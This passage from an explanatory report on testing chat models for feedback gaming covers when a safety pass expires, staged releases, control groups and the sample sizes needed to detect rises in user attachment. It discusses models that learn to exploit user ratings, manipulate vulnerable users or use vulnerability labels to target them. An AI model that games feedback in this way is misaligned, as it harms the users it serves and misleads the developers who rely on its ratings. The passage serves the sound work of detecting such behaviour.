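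- It changes which conversations it discards before training.
- It stops using a fixed set of old ratings and starts training on those of the current model's users.
- It trains for longer or compares more versions.
- It opens the product to a new group, such as teenagers, or promotes it for companionship.

New information can also void a pass, even if the product hasn't changed. If another company reports an exploit that the test didn't contain, the developer has to lower its estimate of the test's sensitivity. 卜 reports a comparable rule in OpenAI's guidelines, under which the company is supposed to activate a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem might invalidate a safety case.

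Developers update deployed chat models often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and each often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. To keep a pass from the original release current, testers would have had to repeat the test after each of the five updates.

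Time alone is a poor guide to when a pass should expire. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. At one version every five hours, Cursor could produce nearly 900 in six months. Repeating the full test for each would be impractical, but Cursor could repeat it whenever the reward, the data filters or the selection rule changed, and run a shorter check on the other versions.

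The shorter check could reuse honest and exploitative replies from earlier tests. The developer would score them with the new reward and see whether the exploitative replies did better, relative to the honest ones, than under the old reward. This takes minutes, but it detects only exploits that somebody has already collected, so it can't replace new training after a major change.

### What can live evidence add?

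Real users have preferences and habits that a simulator may lack. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that studying systems in use gives better evidence about downstream effects than isolated tests of prompts and replies. Suppose a simulated test leaves the probability of exploitation at 43%, and a live trial then finds none. If the trial has an invented sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability falls to 19%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from these two tests is more reasonable than multiplying those from ten tests that share a simulator, because the live trial has different weaknesses.

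The safest way to start is a small release that grows in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving models from research to internal use and then to the public, with a safety review before each stage. The early stages can reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new evaluations before restoring limited use.

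Internal use is less likely to expose feedback gaming, because employees know how these models work and few will depend on one emotionally. A small public release includes more vulnerable people, but also puts them at risk. If a service with 1.2 billion users releases a model to 1% of them, about 12,000 of the people who get it would belong to a type that makes up 0.1% of users.

The developer also needs a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the older model for months. Without one, it can't tell whether a rise in dependence came from the new model or from the season, a change in who uses the service or people's growing familiarity with chatbots. The older model may have its own faults, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o versions apparently did, so a third group could use a model trained without user feedback.

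Detecting an increase in a rare harm requires large groups. Suppose 0.15% of people on the older model show signs of heightened attachment, which was OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT in 2025, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 110,000 people if the classifier makes no mistakes. If it misclassifies 1% of the people who show these signs and 1% of those who don't, each group needs about 760,000. OpenAI could easily test groups this large, but most companies couldn't.

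The measures should differ from the training reward, or the trial will mostly confirm that training worked. Besides ratings, the developer could ask whether people regret acting on the model's advice and whether they see less of their friends. The developer should choose these measures and the subgroups before looking at the results, since about one in twenty unrelated comparisons can be expected to look significant by chance.

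If the company releases whichever version has the lowest reported regret, its outer loop will favour versions whose users don't notice their mistakes. The company can reduce this pressure by using reported regret only to reject versions above a fixed limit, and by leaving some measures for outside auditors.

In a live trial, keeping people on an older model for months may deny them safety improvements, so the company should give those improvements to every group and vary only the training on feedback. It should also decide in advance how much harm will end the trial, because waiting for statistical certainty could let more people get hurt.

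Asking for informed consent may distort the results, because volunteers may be more sceptical than ordinary users and therefore harder to exploit. To measure effects on vulnerable people separately, the company also has to identify them, often from their most private conversations. If labels marking these users as vulnerable reached the training data or the model's memory, the model could use them to target those users.
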